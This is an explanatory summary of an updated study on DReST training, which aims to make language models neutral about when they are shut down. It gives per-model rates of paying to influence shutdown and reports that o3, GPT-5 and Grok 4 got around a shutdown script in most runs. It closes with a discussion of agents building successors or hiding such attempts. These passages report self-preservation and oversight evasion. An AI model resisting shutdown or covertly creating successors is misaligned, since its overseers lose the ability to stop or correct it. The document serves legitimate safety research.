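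The earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that DReST roughly halved the probability of paying to influence shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers later found that the order of the options had partly driven some of these results. They repeated the experiments with other, mostly larger models, random option orders and reasoning before each answer. The October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these shares of answers that paid to influence shutdown:

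| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Low-gain test, ordinary reward | Low-gain test, DReST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

In the low-gain test, influencing shutdown raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points. The effect is consistent across models, but on the main test all four gave something up to influence shutdown in at least about two thirds of their answers. Part of Qwen's gap arose because training with the ordinary reward, the comparison condition, raised its rate from 80.5% to 87.0%.

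On the low-gain test, Qwen's and Granite's rates fell below 50%. If DReST simply made every choice more random, it could pull the rates down towards 50%, but not below it. The models also kept making sensible choices elsewhere, influencing shutdown 95% to 100% of the time when this improved the score for at least one length and lowered it for neither.

The method may reduce performance. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to this problem reduce performance considerably, and that the evidence for catastrophic resistance to shutdown is too weak to show whether the loss is worth it. In the experiment Thorstad examines most closely, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The training studies don't show whether the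 method reduces performance, because their measure of usefulness compares an agent only with the best result for the length it chose. If the best scores for two lengths are 5 and 9, a model that achieves each half the time gets full marks, although it averages 7 and could have scored 9 every time.

These tests cover the timing of shutdown, not whether an agent would rewrite itself or build successors. A reply in the discussion of the update concedes that POST by itself doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents if doing so looks good enough for every possible trajectory length. It adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that building a capable successor without this neutrality would probably take a separate training process. A neutral agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide such an attempt merely to avoid an early shutdown, so people would be more likely to notice it.
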